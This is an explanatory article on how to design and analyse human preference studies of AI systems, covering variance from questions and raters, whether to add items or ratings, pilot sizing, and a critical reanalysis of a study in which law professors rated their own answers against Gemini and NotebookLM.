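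Raters, like the questions, are not a random sample, but researchers still allow for differences between them. Judd and colleagues describe the people in an experiment as a sample of those "that might have been used", which is a weaker requirement than random selection. The 30 questions meet it too, because the researchers would have written different ones on another day. The question term estimates how much the win rate would change with different questions.

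This reply justifies a claim about questions the same researchers would write the same way, but not about everything people ask chatbots, because the researchers may tend to write questions that suit one system.

Leaving out the question term would make matters worse, because it narrows the interval when hand-picking is a reason to be less certain about other questions. Researchers who think their questions don't represent a wider set can use the 2.8 points, but they then have to limit their conclusion to those 30 questions.

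The formula can also overstate the uncertainty when researchers hand-pick the questions. If they always include ten questions about contracts, ten about money and ten about staff, a repeated study would have the same mix of topics. Differences between topics would then add nothing to the uncertainty, so the question variance should include only differences between questions on the same topic.

Simonsohn advises choosing materials that rule out other explanations and looking at the result for each item instead of relying on the average. He thinks five to ten items are often enough. This advice suits a psychologist who wants to know why something happens better than it suits a rating study, where people usually want to know the average win rate.

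Looking at each item is useful in either case. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment in which students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, students chose Black people about equally often in both poses (23% and 22%), but the pose had a significant effect for about half of the individuals. Students chose one man 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other. Similarly, a 50% win rate can come from 30 close contests or from 15 heavy wins and 15 heavy defeats.

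### Mixed models

Researchers can estimate the win rate and the three variances together with a mixed model. The simplest version is

*y* = *μ* + *q* + *r* + *e*

Here *y* is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if they prefer B, and *μ* is the overall win rate. The question changes the chance that a rater will prefer A by *q*, the rater's tastes change it by *r*, and *e* is the remainder. The model is "mixed" because *μ* is fixed, while *q* varies at random between questions and *r* between raters. Software can estimate the variances of *q*, *r* and *e* from the data and calculate the standard error from them, even though each rater saw only a sixth of the questions.

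When raters choose between two answers, researchers usually apply the same idea to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the rater prefers answer A. This keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

When raters score answers one at a time, the statistical model has to separate two kinds of difference between raters. Some score more harshly than others, but this doesn't affect the gap between systems A and B if every rater scores both. Raters can also differ in how much higher they score A than B, which does affect the gap.

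*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) reanalyses an experiment in which more than a thousand people had to recognise words. Before each word, a string of letters flashed up too briefly for most people to notice. People recognised a word about 16 milliseconds faster when the string closely resembled it. Their general speed varied with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, but the benefit from a similar string varied with a standard deviation of only about 5. Of these two figures, only the second affects how uncertain the 16-millisecond estimate is.

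Barr and colleagues found that statistical models can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives if they account for differences between people in general speed or severity, but not in the gap between conditions. They recommend including every kind of variation that the study's design allows.

Omitting the question effect can also make researchers too cautious. When both systems answer the same questions, some will be hard for both, and a statistical model can subtract this shared difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) traces a discrepancy in an earlier draft to an analysis that allowed for differences between categories of question but not between individual questions. That analysis overstated the uncertainty in the gaps between language models.

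### Resampling questions and raters

The bootstrap can also allow for both kinds of variation, with no assumption that their effects follow a bell curve. For the invented study, researchers would:

1. draw 30 questions at random from the 30, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that they get some questions several times and miss others
2. draw 60 raters from the 60 in the same way
3. count each comparison as many times as they drew its question multiplied by the number of times they drew its rater
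4. calculate the win rate.

They would repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting win rates is an estimate of the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval.

This simple version overestimates the standard error in a small study. With the variances above, it would give about 6.6 points instead of 5.3, because multiplying two random counts exaggerates the random variation in single comparisons. Drawing only the questions and keeping all ten comparisons on each would give about 5.0, which is slightly too small because it misses most of the rater variance. A mixed model would usually be more accurate here, if the software can fit it.

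*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalysed a well-known test of whether language models can really reason. The original researchers wrote 50 new versions of each of 100 school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported that accuracy consistently fell on the new versions.

The 5,000 new versions came from only 100 problems, so Długosz and colleagues fitted mixed models that allowed for differences between problems. Some of these mixed models did not give a stable answer, so they drew new samples of the problems, keeping each problem's versions together, and fitted the mixed model to every sample. Only eight of the 20 language models they retested showed a significant change in accuracy.

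Eight of the 20 models had significant results, more than the one that luck alone would produce on average. The other 12 may still have done slightly worse on the new versions. But all the models answered versions of the same 100 problems, so their results are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which could have lowered many models' accuracy at once.

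### Too few questions or raters

All of these methods must estimate how much questions and raters vary, and a handful of questions or raters provides little evidence about that. Even with 30 questions, the true standard error in the invented study could plausibly be from about 4 to 7 points. With five questions, it could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Kishore estimated the variance between three language models as 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

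Researchers can partly allow for this by widening the interval. Instead of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, they would use about 2.05 with 30 questions and 2.78 with five. In the invented study, the interval becomes 49% to 71%.

Another common method, cluster-robust standard errors, accounts for similarity within groups without fully modelling it. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that about 50 are needed. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should produce false positives 5% of the time produce them 8% to 12% of the time. With fewer than about five groups, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that every method is too unreliable to support generalisation, so researchers should only describe their results.

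Many panels are that small, so their ratings provide very little evidence about how much raters vary. Researchers could still calculate an interval for what those few people would prefer on similar questions.

### Tracking raters from one question to the next

An analysis that allows for differences between questions may also need to track who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test how much this tracking matters. In one of its data sets, which was unusually complete, the same 123 people had rated the safety of all 350 conversations.

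In each simulation, the researchers drew conversations and raters from these data to represent a human panel. They then created two artificial systems, A and B, to reproduce the panel's ratings. A's ratings came from a fresh draw of raters. B's were generated the same way, but the researchers then changed 30% of them at random. This made A the better system, and the researchers examined how clearly a test would show it. They scored each system by how often its most common rating of a conversation matched the panel's.

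They drew the raters in two ways. First, they chose a new set for every conversation, so drawing a severe rater for one conversation did not affect who rated the next. Second, they chose one set and used those people's ratings of every conversation, as in a real study where everyone rates everything.

With 5,000 ratings (40 for each of 125 conversations), the p-value was 0.019 with new raters for each conversation and 0.045 with the same raters throughout. The average gap between A and B was almost the same in both cases, so the p-value rose mainly because the results varied more across simulations. Both p-values are below 0.05, but a researcher who did not track the raters would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

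The effect was larger when the systems were more alike. When the researchers changed only 20% of B's ratings, the test needed 25,000 ratings to reach significance with new raters for each conversation, and 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout. In a second data set, where the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

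These systems imitated raters, whereas the systems in a preference study write answers for raters to judge, so the exact figures may not carry over. The formula suggests that the problem is serious when a few raters each judge many questions. In the invented study, each rater judges only five questions of each type, and accounting for who gave each rating raises the standard error only from 5.1 to 5.3 points. If ten people had judged all 30 questions instead, the rater term would be 0.012/10, or 0.0012, and the standard error would be 6.1 points. The p-value for the 60% win rate would then be about 0.10. An analysis that ignored who gave each rating would still give a standard error of 5.1 points and a p-value of about 0.05.

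Other researchers can check this only if the published data include a code for each rater, which can be an anonymous number beside each rating. Pandita and colleagues found that public data sets often leave this code out.

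## Whether to add questions or raters

Suppose the researchers in the invented study can pay for 300 comparisons on professional judgement. Ten raters could judge each of 30 questions, as before, or one rater could judge each of 300 questions. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, which would give an overall sense of the restaurant's quality, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals, which would reveal more about those dishes.

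"Adding raters" can mean putting more people on the panel or collecting more ratings of each question. These are separate decisions. A study that collects only one rating for each of 300 questions could still have 60 raters, each rating five questions.

### The case for one rating per question

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied the simpler problem of finding out which of two programs is right more often when sorting items into two categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. Researchers check the programs against labels from people, who sometimes make mistakes. For the same money, they could collect one label per item, or collect three labels per item for a third as many items and use the majority's label. Dorner and Hardt proved that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better program.

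Mistakes in the labels make the gap between the programs look smaller. If one program is more accurate by *ε* and each label is right with probability *q*, the expected measured gap is (2*q* − 1)*ε*. When labels are right 70% of the time, this is 0.4*ε*. The majority of three such labels is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.568*ε*, a factor of 1.42. Labelling three times as many items once each helps more, because it reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The gain from a majority of three is never above 1.5, so single labels are always better in this calculation.

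The calculation is not a full proof, because it relies on an upper limit for the chance of picking the wrong program, and the limit could be looser for one method than for the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which this chance really shrinks as the number of items grows. Let *x* be the probability that an item counts in favour of the better program, *y* the probability that it counts in favour of the worse one, and *z* the probability that it favours neither. With enough items, each new one multiplies the chance of error by about

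2√(*xy*) + *z*

Suppose the programs are right 80% and 70% of the time, labels are right 75% of the time, and all the mistakes are independent. With single labels, *x* is 0.215, *y* is 0.165 and *z* is 0.62, so each label multiplies the chance of error by 0.9967. With the majority of three labels per item, each item multiplies it by 0.9937 but uses three labels. Another 1,000 labels would make an error about 27 times less likely with single labels, but only about 8 times less likely with three per item.

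The rest of the proof shows that this holds for labels of any quality. It starts from labels no better than guesses, which are useless however researchers collect them, and shows that the advantage of single labels grows as labels become more accurate. The theorem applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, many with few items, and found no meaningful exception.

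The result depends on several assumptions:

- each label is more likely to be right than wrong
- the right label is the one that most people in the whole pool of possible raters would choose
- mistakes in the labels don't favour the worse program
- new items cost almost nothing.

Opinion questions can break the first assumption, because if people are evenly split, neither label is more likely to be right. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for researchers who want to know how accurate a program is, not just which program is better. If labels are right 75% of the time, a program that is 80% accurate will seem to be 65% accurate, and labelling more items once each won't correct this.

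Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) give similar advice in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, based on real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. Three translators checked each translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often one study's ranking of the systems held up in another.

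Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of studies in which the second study agrees with the direction of every significant difference in the first. For example, if the first study finds A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second must put both A ahead of B and C ahead of D, though its gaps need not be significant.

Riley and colleagues found that studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents, so they recommend one rating per item. Rankings were also much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, which happens automatically in side-by-side comparisons. For English–German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking.

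A stable ranking can still be wrong, because the same mistake may recur each time a study is repeated. The raters were also experts who did this work regularly, and Riley and colleagues warn that their own advice may not suit less experienced raters.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* likewise found that, for the same number of ratings, giving each rater different documents reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as having several raters score the same ones. But in simulations with 100 documents and three ratings per summary, statistical power fell sharply when only a few people did all the rating, so a study that collects one rating per question still benefits from having several raters.

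### The case for many ratings per question

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, argue that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few. They fitted a simulator to seven collections of human ratings, including social media comments that people had scored for toxicity. For each imaginary comment, the simulator draws an average score and a spread, and generates as many ratings as the researchers want. System A's ratings come from the same distribution as people's, and system B's come from a slightly altered one, so A is better. The researchers used these simulated ratings to study how many a test needs to show that difference.

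One test compared systems by how far their average rating of each comment was from people's average rating. With 1,000 comments, the difference between systems was statistically significant only with at least 25 ratings per comment. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer comments with as many as 100 ratings each often helped, because it made each comment's average more precise.

The advice changed when Homan and colleagues counted the comments on which each system was closer to people's average rating. Of the measures they tested, this is the most like a win rate. With it, adding comments helped more than adding ratings. If system A's error on a comment is 0.10 and system B's is 0.12, A wins that comment, and it still wins if new ratings move its error to 0.11.

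Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Their simulator gives each item a mix of opinions, say 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and draws the ratings from it. System A uses the same mix as people, while system B's mix is 30% noise in the results below. The researchers tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

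The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result, with the number of ratings per item that worked best for that total in brackets. Majority-vote accuracy is how often a system's most common rating for an item matches people's most common rating. Total variation compares the share of ratings in every category, so it penalises a system that rates an item "toxic" 90% of the time when only 70% of people do.

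| Data | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For every data set, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. But for majority-vote accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five data sets, so the advice to collect more than ten doesn't apply to every measure.

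The totals also cover very few items. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover about one tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because system B's mix of opinions is noisier than A's on every item. Real systems may each be better on some questions, and a single tweet could not show which is better on average, however many people rated it. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that it did not test other kinds of noise or collect new ratings to check the results.

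The simulators in both papers also treated ratings of different items as independent, even though real raters each judge many items. When Pandita and colleagues later tracked raters from item to item, the best number of ratings per item for estimating average error rose from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

### What the researchers want to estimate

Whether to add questions or raters depends mostly on what researchers want to estimate. To learn how opinion divides on a particular question, they need many ratings of that question. If six of ten raters prefer A's answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar raters who prefer it is 31% to 83%. If 60 of 100 do, the interval is 50% to 69%. With only one rating per question, researchers can't tell whether people agree on a question, which matters if they see disagreement as part of the result.

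Researchers who want to learn which system people prefer on average don't need a precise result for each question, because the errors on different questions partly cancel out. In the invented study, A's win rate on professional judgement has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Questions contribute 0.06/30 to the variance of the win rate, raters 0.012/60 and everything else 0.168/300. The table shows what happens if the researchers change the denominators.

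| Design | Questions | Raters | Comparisons | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 60 | 300 | 5.3 |
| Twice the raters and comparisons | 30 | 120 | 600 | 4.9 |
| Twice the questions | 60 | 60 | 300 | 4.2 |
| One rating per question | 300 | 60 | 300 | 3.1 |

Doubling the questions helps more than doubling the raters and comparisons, even though it requires no extra ratings. With a 60% win rate, doubling the questions would lower the p-value from 0.06 to about 0.02.

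If raters vary more than questions, adding raters helps more than adding questions. Suppose that on opinion questions, some people nearly always prefer A's blunt style and others B's tact, so that the rater variance is 0.06 and the question variance is only 0.012. The original design then has a standard error of 4.4 points. Doubling the questions reduces it to 4.2, while doubling both the raters and the comparisons reduces it to 3.4. Doubling the raters without adding comparisons, so that each rater makes half as many, still reduces it to 3.8.

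The number of questions and raters already in the study matters too. If three experts judged all 30 questions of professional judgement, raters would contribute 0.012/3, or 0.004, and questions only 0.002. The researchers should then look for more experts, even though questions vary five times as much as raters do. In general, it helps most to add more of whichever has the larger variance when divided by the number already in the study.

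#### When questions are expensive

So far, new questions have been free. In practice, someone has to write each question and check it, and an expert may need to prepare a list of what a good answer should contain. Suppose a comparison costs £1 and a question costs £10, so that the original 30 questions and 300 comparisons cost £600. For about the same money, the researchers could choose any of these:

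| Questions | Ratings per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.0 |

One rating per question is now the worst choice, because the researchers spend most of their money on questions and can afford only 54 comparisons. If the number of raters stays the same, the best number of ratings per question is

√(cost of a question / cost of a comparison × remainder / question variance)

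The best number of ratings per question here is √(10 × 0.168/0.06), or about five. Ten would be best only if a question cost about 36 times as much as a comparison.

Having a few ratings of each question also lets researchers notice faulty questions. If raters split evenly on what should be an easy question, its wording may be unclear. Dorner and Hardt suggest collecting several labels per item for a small sample at the start, to improve the instructions and choose suitable raters, then collecting one label per item.

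### Ranking speech systems

Ranking several systems usually takes more data than comparing two. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of computer speech in Indian languages, 1,915 raters made more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems. The researchers then checked how many raters would have been enough for nearly the same ranking. They called a ranking stable if its Spearman rank correlation with the full study's was at least 0.95.

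Reaching a correlation of 0.95 took about 200 raters for five systems and 100 for seven. Five systems needed more raters because the threshold is stricter for them. If two neighbouring systems swap places, the correlation falls to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven. The number of raters needed also depends on how close the systems are in quality.

In the speech study, which covered ten languages, stable rankings with 200 raters also required about 1,000 different sentences for five or seven systems and about 500 for three. A small study with a few dozen questions falls far short of that, but its researchers may only want to compare two systems in one language.

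Raters in the full study averaged about 63 comparisons each. At that rate, 100 to 200 raters would make between 6,000 and 13,000 comparisons, compared with 900 in the invented study. Adding raters also added comparisons, so these results don't show how to divide a fixed budget between questions and raters.

Even when the ranking was stable, small gaps between systems' scores were uncertain. With 100 raters and seven systems, the 95% confidence intervals for the scores were about 21 points wide on average. That is narrow enough to separate the top system from the second, which were 72 points apart in the full study, but too wide to separate the second from the third, which were about five points apart.

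### Choosing numbers from a pilot study

Researchers can estimate the question and rater variances from a small pilot study before the main study. Several raters must judge each pilot question, and each rater must judge several questions. For example, 20 raters could each judge five of 20 questions, with five raters assigned to each question.

Next, the researchers should decide how small a preference they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, the standard error must be at most 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. They shouldn't plan around the pilot's win rate, because its standard error would be about 7 points.

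If the pilot gave the variances used above for professional judgement, and each rater in the main study judged five questions of this type, any of these designs would be large enough:

| Ratings per question | Questions | Comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | 226 | 46 |
| 2 | 137 | 274 | 55 |
| 5 | 83 | 415 | 83 |
| 10 | 65 | 650 | 130 |

The researchers can work out what each design would cost and choose the cheapest. With fewer than 48 questions, no number of raters would be enough. The original 30 questions would give at most a 61% chance of detecting the preference, even with unlimited raters.

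These numbers are only as accurate as the pilot's estimates. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of medical trials, suggests that a pilot needs at least 70 people to estimate a standard deviation precisely. It also finds that studies planned from pilots tend to have too little power. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* lists other rules of thumb, such as 30 people in total or 12 per treatment, and notes that a larger pilot can allow a smaller main study.

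Those rules are about the number of people, but in a rating study the number of pilot questions matters too. If the true question variance is 0.06, a pilot with 20 questions and five ratings of each could easily give an estimate of 0.03. Researchers who planned on five ratings per question would then use 64 questions instead of 83, and their chance of detecting the preference would be 69% instead of 80%.

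Researchers can simulate many pilot studies to see how much their planned sample size depends on chance. *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning* simulated 100 researchers who each drew a pilot of 20 to 40 people from the same population and used it to calculate how many people the main study needed.

Aiming for 90% power is a simple precaution. In the example, researchers who underestimated the question variance would then use 86 questions and have an actual power of about 81%.

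## A test case: sixteen law professors and forty questions

Researchers can rarely choose exactly how many raters they have. For a study published in May 2026, Salinas and colleagues asked law professors to compare one another's answers with those of language models. They invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular American textbook, and 16 professors from 14 law schools took part.

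Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten of each type:

| Question type | Example | Labelled "clear answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Case or code | Why did the court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? | 9 of 10 |
| Doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 6 of 10 |
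| Hypothetical | Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then revokes the promise when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner claim the prize? | 8 of 10 |
| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? | 1 of 10 |

The last column shows how many questions had one clear answer or a narrow range of compatible answers, according to the professor who wrote each question.

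Each professor then answered about ten questions that colleagues had written. The professors were asked to write as they would speak in office hours, to take no more than three minutes per answer and to avoid research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could consult the textbook.

Finally, the professors rated the answers. They saw two unlabelled answers side by side, at least one from a model, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They couldn't call a tie, and nobody rated their own answers. They could also flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. Together they made 2,918 comparisons, with a median of 200 per professor.

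| Source of the answers | Win rate | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% against professors | 3.4% |
| NotebookLM | 74.8% against professors | 3.6% |
| Professors, on average | 24.7% against the models | 12.1% |
| Individual professors | 3.0% to 51.2% against the models | 1.0% to 39.8% |

### How firm the preference is

All 16 professors preferred the models' answers more often than their colleagues'. The least enthusiastic preferred the models' answers in 56% of comparisons. If professors like these were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all 16 leaning the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about 0.00003. This calculation, called a sign test, counts each professor once, so it doesn't matter that each made many comparisons.

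The same test can be applied to the professors as writers. Only one of the 16 won more than half of their comparisons with the models, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. Above the Law's *Did Chat GPT Just Replace Law School Office Hours* (2026) asked whether the sample was big enough, and it was big enough to show which answers professors like these prefer.

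The exact size of the preference is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The supplement describes several methods, and they allow for different things:

| Result | Method | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates | Wilson interval | No repetition: it treats every comparison as independent |
| Harm rates | Bootstrap | Several ratings of the same answer |
| Effects of length and style | Two-way clustered standard errors | Several comparisons by the same rater or of the same two answers |
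| Overall ranking | Robust standard errors | Testing several systems at once, but not repeated raters or questions |

None of these methods accounts for each professor writing about ten answers, or for several answers responding to the same question. Who wrote an answer matters a lot here, because some professors' answers won far more often than others'.

A rough calculation can include the variation among writers, raters and questions. The range of the writers' win rates suggests a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points for writers, and the gap between the average rater and the least enthusiastic one suggests about 11 points for raters. The figure for questions below is an assumption.

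| Source | Number | Standard deviation (points) | Contribution to the standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 16 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Raters | 16 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Questions | 40 | 15 | 2.4 |
| All three | | | 5.1 |

The squares of the contributions add, as in the earlier variance formula. The 95% confidence interval for the models' average win rate of 75% is then about 65% to 85%, all of it far above 50%. If every comparison were independent, the interval would extend only about two percentage points either way.

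The ranking of the two models is less certain. Gemini won about 60% of its direct comparisons with NotebookLM, and Salinas and colleagues report that it was significantly stronger overall. This surprised them, because NotebookLM had access to the textbook. They suggest that Gemini's training may already have covered first-year contract law, or that long extracts made NotebookLM's answers less focused on the question. Their statistical test did not account for repeated raters or questions, so Gemini's lead may be partly due to chance.

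### Ten questions of each type

Salinas and colleagues report that the models' advantage was similar for all four question types. Both models did best on cases and code, where Gemini won 77.2% of comparisons and NotebookLM 76.8%. Both did worst on hypotheticals, where Gemini won 74.2% and NotebookLM 72.7%.

This is weak evidence that the advantage really is similar across question types. If win rates vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for one type is 15/√10, or 4.7 points. Each win rate could be off by about 9 points either way, and the difference between two types by about 13. The observed differences are 3 or 4 points, but the results are compatible with true differences of more than 10. If questions varied half as much, the difference between two types could still be off by almost 7 points.

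The results are also weaker evidence about questions of judgement than the publicity implies. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga contrasts law with fields that have right answers. But the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. They labelled only ten as unclear, on the grounds that the legal standard was vague or the authorities were missing or in conflict. Six of those ten were about policy.

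Raters also preferred the models' answers on the unclear questions, and Salinas and colleagues found no significant differences between labels. But ten questions are too few to show that the models are as good at judgement as at recall. Only two questions contained a false premise, which is not enough to test whether the models would correct a confused student.

In Stanford Law School's podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko, who led the study, argues that the findings probably extend to other areas of law because the results were similar across types. He also mentions a colleague's study of intellectual property law in which the models did less well. That study differed in other ways too, so the subject may not be the reason.

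### From agreement to a shared standard

Salinas and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that agreement among experts can reveal a professional standard even where no answer is uniquely right. Their argument is roughly:

1. If the professors shared nothing but a general preference for the models' answers, they would agree only as often as that preference required.
2. They agreed more often than that.
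3. So they were applying a shared standard, and the models did well by it.

To support premise 2, the researchers took comparisons between Gemini and a professor that at least two people had rated. They calculated how often two raters made the same choice, and compared this with a minimum of |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of raters who chose Gemini's answer. Across the whole study, each pair of answers received about four ratings on average. With four raters, the possible results are:

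| How the four raters split | Agreement between two raters | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3–1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2–2 | 33% | 0% |

Agreement can never be below this minimum, and it exceeds the minimum only when at least two raters are on each side. Raters who chose by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, while the minimum would average 37.5%. So the excess that Salinas and colleagues found doesn't show that the professors shared a standard.

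A better benchmark is how often the professors would agree if each independently chose Gemini's answer 75.9% of the time. Two of them would then both choose Gemini's answer 57.6% of the time and both choose the colleague's 5.8% of the time, so they would agree about 63% of the time.

| Question type | Observed agreement | Kappa, relative to 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | 65% | 0.04 |
| Hypotheticals | 65% | 0.04 |
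| Case or code | 68% | 0.13 |
| Policy | 77% | 0.37 |

There is some agreement beyond a shared preference for Gemini, but little outside the policy questions. Agreement on policy was high even though those questions had the fewest clear answers, but there were only ten of them.

Another analysis in the paper provides better evidence for premise 2. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's if other raters also tended to choose that colleague's answers. The professors seem to have roughly agreed about which colleagues wrote good answers.

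But premise 3 doesn't follow even if premise 2 is true, because people can agree for bad reasons. If all 16 professors liked long answers or a confident tone, they would agree about which colleagues wrote well and would also prefer a system that wrote that way. Yang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, warn that raters who agree may be responding to surface cues only loosely related to quality.

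There is some evidence of such cues in legal grading. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, cites studies in which longer answers and answers with more legal jargon got higher grades. It also describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, so the professors agreed to some extent, but this figure doesn't show how much of that agreement came from a shared standard of good legal reasoning.

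A shared standard can also be too narrow. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a blog post about the study, points out that law depends on disagreement and that some of the best teaching rejects the consensus. A model that gives the answer most professors would accept may help clear up confusion but also make students' ideas more alike. The study compared answers one pair at a time, so it did not test this.

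### Length and style

To address the objection about surface features, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of every answer: length, readability, structure, confident tone, nuance, references to legal sources, and "pedagogical support", measured by counting question marks and phrases that guide a student. They used the differences in these features between two answers to predict which one a professor would choose.

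Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Answers that were easier to read or had more pedagogical support were less likely to win. Confident tone had no clear effect, which is evidence against one version of the objection.

The models won more often than these features predicted, and the gap was largest where the features most favoured the professor's answer. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the content of the answers probably explains part of it.

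That is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. Counting certain words is a crude way to measure tone or nuance, and the professors may have liked a smoothness that none of the seven measures captured. If so, the models would also have scored higher than predicted, even if their content was no better.

A professor who prefers a longer answer because it mentions an important exception is judging its content, so length isn't only a matter of style. Nyarko's impression was that the models' answers were often more complete and covered exceptions that professors left out.

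The researchers tried to control length by telling both models to aim for about 90 words and normally stay between 50 and 108. That range covered the middle half of the sample answers that professors had submitted with their own questions. But the raters saw a different set of professors' answers, written later in response to other people's questions. Also, a quarter of the sample answers were shorter than 50 words, while the models were told never to write so little.

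An experiment could better separate the effects of length and content. An editor could cut each model's answer to the length of the professor's answer it is paired with, or rewrite both in the same style without changing what they say. If professors still chose the models' answers about 75% of the time, length and style would be much less plausible explanations for their preference.

### Three minutes to write

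A professor who writes 90 words in three minutes is writing 30 words a minute, including time to think, and will naturally leave out exceptions. The study therefore compared the models' answers with professors' quick answers, and professors with more time might have done much better.

Salinas and colleagues chose the limit to imitate a busy professor with a queue of students. That makes the comparison useful to a student who would otherwise get a hurried reply. But it is less fair to professors than it sounds, because in office hours they speak instead of typing and can ask what the student has misunderstood.

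Unfamiliar questions do not seem to explain the result. Professors reported that 14 of their 153 answers required research or were about subjects they didn't teach, and excluding those answers left the result almost unchanged. A simple way to test the effect of the time limit would be to give some professors three minutes per answer and others fifteen.

### Who took part

Of the 60 professors invited, 16 (27%) took part. They were more likely than the full group to teach at one of the top 14 law schools (38% against 22%) and to have tenure (94% against 83%), and less likely to be women (25% against 33%). Salinas and colleagues say that they measured these professors' standard, which others may not share.

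Interest in AI may matter more than any of these characteristics, and the paper doesn't compare participants' interest with non-participants'. But the result would hold even if the sample were considerably biased. For all 60 professors to be evenly divided, the 44 who did not take part would have to prefer their colleagues' answers in about 59% of comparisons. None of the 16 participants preferred them in more than 44%.

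Most or all of the raters were probably also co-authors on the paper. It lists 16 co-authors at 14 institutions outside Stanford, which matches the number of raters and the number of their schools. Salinas and colleagues credit one of these co-authors with helping to conceive the study and another with helping to write the first draft. The textbook's three authors are on the list too. The raters also knew that the study compared professors with models.

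This matters little if the raters couldn't tell which answers came from models. The researchers standardised the formatting and removed statements such as "I am just an LLM". Nyarko says no professor reported recognising the models' answers, though he accepts that some might have. Asking the professors to guess after each choice would have helped test this. Nyarko also says that many of them had not expected the models to come close, so an obvious bias in the models' favour seems unlikely.

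### A model as the rater

The professors rated answers in August 2025. To include newer systems without asking the professors for more time, Salinas and colleagues used a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the rater. It made 42,652 comparisons covering nine additional systems. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every system ranked above the professors.

The researchers first checked Maverick against the professors. For each professor, they took the majority choice of the other raters on the answers that professor had compared. Maverick agreed with these majorities about as often as the professor who agreed with them most.

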